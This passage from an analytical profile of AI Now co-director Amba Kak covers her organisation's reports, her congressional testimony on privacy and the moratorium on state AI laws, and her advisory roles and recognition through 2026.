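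The mistake is understandable, because the 2023 report had called for companies to prove their products fit for release and had compared this with the regulation of food and medicine. Requiring approval before release is close to creating an FDA-style agency, but existing regulators could also approve products in their own fields.

The drug project began in early 2023. AI Now brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others to compare the drug and AI industries, and published a first memo, *What Can We Learn From the FDA Model for AI Regulation*, in January 2024. Several of its lessons concern information. Amy Kapczynski, one of the project's advisers, observed that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies do the research. The FDA assesses whether a drug is effective as well as safe. AI policy has mostly focused on harm, and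 AI Now wanted developers to supply evidence of benefit too, because a regulator cannot weigh risks against unmeasured benefits.

The FDA's strength comes from controlling which drugs enter the market. Once a drug is on sale, it is much harder for the agency to act. AI systems need no equivalent approval before release, and fines are small enough for the largest companies to treat as a running cost.

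But premarket approval can also protect companies already in the market, which makes the FDA an awkward model for people worried about concentrated power. Myers West and Kak acknowledge that drug regulation has reduced competition, and they ask whether licensing of the kind Microsoft had lobbied for would favour incumbents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable systems. AI Now quotes stronger criticism from two opponents of licensing, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who called an FDA for algorithms a recipe for "technological stagnation". Companies also pay for the FDA's reviews, which keeps the agency staffed but gives the industry leverage over it. Given these drawbacks, AI Now's refusal to endorse a new agency looks more like a consequence of its own argument about power than an evasion.

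### *Artificial Power*

In 2023 Kak and Myers West described regulators as ready to act. By July 2024 they thought approval before release was a long way off in the United States, citing a divided Congress, recent Supreme Court rulings and investors' growing support for deregulation. Their next large report, *Artificial Power*, written with Brennan and published on 3 June 2025, responded to these changes. It kept the argument about a few firms' control of AI but gave more attention to what happens when employers and governments use AI.

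The central distinction is between AI that people use and AI that others use on them, in the wording reproduced by the Social Science Research Council's *Artificial Power*. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is using AI, but someone whose benefits claim goes through a scoring system may never see the software and cannot choose another supplier. In its work on drugs, AI Now had likewise distinguished the organisation that buys an AI system from the people subject to it. The distinction also recalls Kak's earlier writing on Aadhaar, in which the person at the fingerprint reader had rarely chosen it.

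The 2025 report also says more about the ideas that help companies avoid regulation. One of these, the rivalry with China, was already in the 2023 version. The Digital Government Hub's *Artificial Power* (2025) describes two more: the promise of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and the belief that the technology's advance is inevitable. Brennan and her co-authors argue that such ideas draw attention away from who owns the technology and whom it harms.

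They addressed the report to community organisers and the public as well as to policymakers. Its contributors included people from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the New York Civil Liberties Union and TechTonic Justice, as well as Richardson and Whittaker, who was by then at the messaging service Signal. The emphasis had shifted, but the 2023 report had already recommended worker organising and shareholder campaigns for times when legislation stalled.

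The wider scope makes the report more relevant to people's lives but stretches the idea of concentrated power, because AI can harm people without making a large company stronger. If a small vendor's software wrongly denies someone benefits, more competition among cloud companies will not help. The bans and the reversed burden of proof that Kak and Myers West proposed in 2023 would help that person more than their antitrust measures would.

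## Rules for AI companies in her testimony, public roles and recognition since 2023

Kak has testified before Congress three times. The first two hearings, in October 2023 and July 2024, dealt with data and AI. At the third, in May 2025, she defended state AI laws that the House was about to vote to suspend.

### Privacy law as AI law

Kak testified before the House Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce on 18 October 2023 (AI Now Institute, 2023). The hearing was about data protection as a foundation for the use of AI, and she testified on the same subject before the Senate Commerce Committee on 11 July 2024. The United States had no general federal privacy law at the time, and the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, was promoting the American Privacy Rights Act, a bill she had negotiated with a House Republican. One of the other witnesses came from Mozilla, Kak's former employer.

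Kak's main request was for data minimisation, a rule that a company may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. In her oral statement, she used the example of Recall, a Microsoft feature that continuously takes screenshots of a user's computer activity. Under such a rule, Microsoft would have to decide before release what the screenshots are for, whether that purpose requires all of them, and how long to keep them. Kak also wanted the company to document whether the feature's usefulness outweighs the danger of creating such a record. A security researcher had found that malware could easily extract the whole record. Kak thought a strong rule would probably have discouraged Microsoft from developing the feature.

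Recall is a difficult case for the rule, though. If the stated purpose is to let people search everything they have seen, the feature does need everything. It could then be stopped only if the benefit were judged not worth the risk, and a company and a regulator may well disagree about that. Minimisation gives a clearer answer when a car records and shares driving data that it doesn't need in order to run. Cantwell described such a case in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's transcript of the hearing (2025). A Seattle man's car insurance went up by 21% because his Chevy Volt had recorded his driving habits and passed them to data brokers, who shared them with his insurer.

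Kak made the longer argument in her written statement, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, which she submitted on behalf of Myers West as well as herself. Kak and Myers West argued that AI is not wholly new, because AI systems depend on data, computing power and labour, which existing kinds of law already deal with. Competition law can restrain cloud companies, copyright can protect artists from image generators, and privacy law can limit the use of personal data. They wanted to use and strengthen these laws before designing new ones for AI. They said that starting from scratch would cause delay and give the existing companies a large say in the result.

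Privacy law can affect an AI system at several stages. During training, it can limit which personal data a developer uses, or at least require the developer to tell people. Kak told the senators that Meta had notified its European users about training AI on their data, but not its American users, because no American law required it to. Once a system is in use, it may leak personal information from its training data or infer sensitive facts from prompts that look anonymous. Lawmakers can also use privacy law to ban a practice, as Kak wanted for software marketed as able to recognise emotions. As an example, the written statement wrongly describes OpenAI's Sora as a chatbot that could detect feelings in a voice. Sora generates video, and the demonstration that fits the description was of GPT-4o.

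Kak also worried about how AI companies would make money. In mid-2024 she saw no proven business model that would cover the cost of large models. She expected financial pressure to drive companies back to surveillance-based advertising, now with chatbots that could learn a great deal about their users.

She and Myers West also repeated their 2023 argument that limits on data would weaken the largest companies. They added that a small model trained on high-quality data can outperform a larger one trained without it. A privacy law could reduce the large companies' advantage through purpose limitation, which stops a company from reusing data collected for one service in an unrelated one. A law that restricted only the buying and scraping of data would hurt newcomers more than large companies, because newcomers have few users of their own. Google's Privacy Sandbox had raised the same problem.

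Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, also wanted a national privacy standard, but he opposed this bill. He said it gave the FTC too much power and that its rules on algorithms would help officials police speech. He also predicted that it would benefit giant companies at the expense of small ones. Kak was thinking of the data that large companies would lose, while Cruz was thinking of the lawyers that small companies would have to pay. A privacy law could easily have both effects, and which is larger would depend on how Congress wrote it.

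### The moratorium on state AI laws

Congress did not pass the privacy bill. When Kak appeared before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 21 May 2025, members were still arguing about who was to blame. In the transcript, House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), Democrats blamed Republican leaders. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican chairing the hearing, replied that Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier bill.

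The argument mattered because the full committee had just approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, as part of the Republicans' tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI or automated decision systems, but not general laws, such as those against fraud, when someone broke them using AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in five months. He wanted the moratorium to last months rather than years, and said the ten-year term would motivate everyone to negotiate a federal law.

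Kak objected that the moratorium would remove state protections when there were almost no federal ones to replace them. She said about half of the states' proposed laws concerned deepfakes, and that another common type required companies to tell people when they used AI in areas such as health care and employment. She considered these laws a minimum. She argued that without them, people would have to rely on slow, expensive lawsuits, and that some harms cannot be undone. Her main example was a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. A lawsuit blames the company for his death.

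She also mentioned software that had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas, and a system in Michigan that had falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. These are good examples of AI that others use on people, but they are awkward for a defence of the states because state agencies were using the software. They support her case only to the extent that the moratorium would also have blocked laws controlling what those agencies buy.

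Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued for the moratorium. He said that a start-up would face hundreds of different definitions and legal duties, and that states could not even agree on what "artificial intelligence" means. He added that laws on deceptive practices and civil rights already applied to AI. He cited as a precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing discriminatory taxes on the internet. He also cited Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado, who had signed the first broad state AI law in 2024 and now supported a federal moratorium.

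Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, spoke mostly about the European Union's AI Act. He supported the moratorium as a "timeout" and pointed out that the EU would never let each member state regulate AI by itself. He put the cost of complying with one element of the European law at 330,000 euros. When a congressman asked him what a patchwork of American laws would cost, he said it was too early for good data.

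Kak replied that the Colorado law had little to do with Europe. It required disclosures and impact assessments, which she described as common sense. By 2025 she was therefore defending impact assessments, which she had criticised as too limited in her earlier work with Richardson, though the two positions are compatible because a weak safeguard can be worth keeping.

On competition with China, she said states were making AI more attractive to investors by removing "snake-oil salesmen" from the market. She added that a country that hopes AI will cure cancer should not be cutting billions of dollars from the National Institutes of Health.

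Thierer's complaint about conflicting definitions is a good argument for a single federal law, but a weaker one for suspending state laws before that law exists. His precedent does not help much either, because a state that cannot tax the internet loses revenue but does not leave its residents exposed to a dangerous product. The moratorium could also have made a federal law harder to pass, because companies would have had less reason to accept one. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, similarly thought Congress would feel less urgency.

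It is harder to say how much protection the general laws would have given. Kak argued that if those laws were enough, companies would not be selling chatbots that exploit children. But dangerous products also appear in markets with specific laws, so her argument does not show which kind of law works better. Heather's example was also inconclusive. New Orleans police had secretly used facial recognition in a way inconsistent with a city ordinance, which he saw as a failure of enforcement rather than a gap in the law. But the moratorium might have suspended local ordinances of that sort.

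The House passed the tax bill, including the moratorium, the day after the hearing. On 1 July the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium, and the bill became law without it. Many groups opposed the moratorium, including 40 state attorneys general, so it is hard to isolate the effect of Kak's testimony.

She does not appear to have testified before Congress since. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) is about a hearing on 11 June 2026 at which Myers West spoke. Katie Wells, also a colleague, testified to a House subcommittee that month. The institute's list of announcements includes remarks Kak made to the UN General Assembly on AI governance in September 2025.

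### AI safety and the companies' own proposals

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies discussed the risks of the most capable models. TIME describes Kak as one of a handful of civil-society representatives there. Her Senate statement eight months later focused instead on harms already happening.

Kak has argued that safety rules should be in place before harm occurs. In her House testimony, she asked for "bright-line rules", simple prohibitions that keep certain products off the market. She also asked for accountability from both the developer of a model and the business that uses it. She said that large developers tend to blame the smaller firms downstream, which often lack the information to find out what went wrong.

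In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), an interview broadcast on 27 August, Kak made the same case about social media. Meta had agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion, and to change its products for underage users, after prosecutors in 47 states accused it of deliberately making the products addictive. Kak called this the least the company could do. She said fines and lawsuits come too late, and that the rules should deal with the business model that causes the harm. The settlement gives some support to people who would rely on existing law, because it shows that prosecutors can obtain changes to a product as well as money, but it came after years of the harm Kak wanted to prevent.

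She also said in that interview that the time had passed for asking technology executives to answer "what are fundamentally social and political questions". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development of their models on 12 September, just over two weeks after the interview. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) describes the plan of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and for governments to regulate AI and coordinate across borders. OpenAI also supported mandatory national safety requirements.

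Kak does not seem to have commented publicly on these proposals. Her earlier statements suggest that she would not accept a voluntary slowdown in place of law, but Amodei and OpenAI were asking for law too. She would more likely disagree with them about who writes it and which harms it covers. Several of her colleagues at AI Now took part in the debate that autumn, but their comments are not evidence of her position. She appeared on the podcast *Agents of Tech* on 15 October. AI Now Institute's *Press* summarises her subjects as the power of technology monopolies, regulation, and a "slow bailout" of AI companies at public expense.

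### Advisory work and boards

According to her AI Now Institute biography, Kak served on the transition team of Zohran Mamdani, who won New York's mayoral election in November 2025. She chairs the steering council of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and sits on the board of Kinfolk Tech, a non-profit that uses augmented reality to create monuments to Black history. The biography also says that she regularly advises members of Congress, the White House, the European Commission and the British government, but does not describe her advice.

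Whether Kak is still on the board of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the messaging service Signal, is less certain. AI Now lists her as a current member, while Tech Policy Press says that she "served" on it and on a committee of the Mozilla Foundation's board. AI Now's biography mentions the Mamdani transition, so it must have been revised after the election, while the Tech Policy Press biography is undated. AI Now's is therefore the better guide for now, though its line about Signal may be out of date, since organisations often update only part of a biography.

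Mamdani also spoke at the People's AI Assembly, which AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union hosted in New York on 19 October 2026. He argued that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable and backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. The other speakers included the writers Arundhati Roy, Naomi Klein and Karen Hao, and Lina Khan, who had brought Kak to the FTC five years earlier. AI Now's summaries of the press coverage do not mention Kak, and it is unclear whether she spoke or helped to organise the event.

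### Recognition

TIME named Kak one of the 100 most influential people in AI in September 2024, two months after her Senate testimony. Its profile calls AI Now one of the industry's leading critics and quotes her as saying that technology policy is "about understanding power". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, has also given an award to AI Now, though not to Kak personally.
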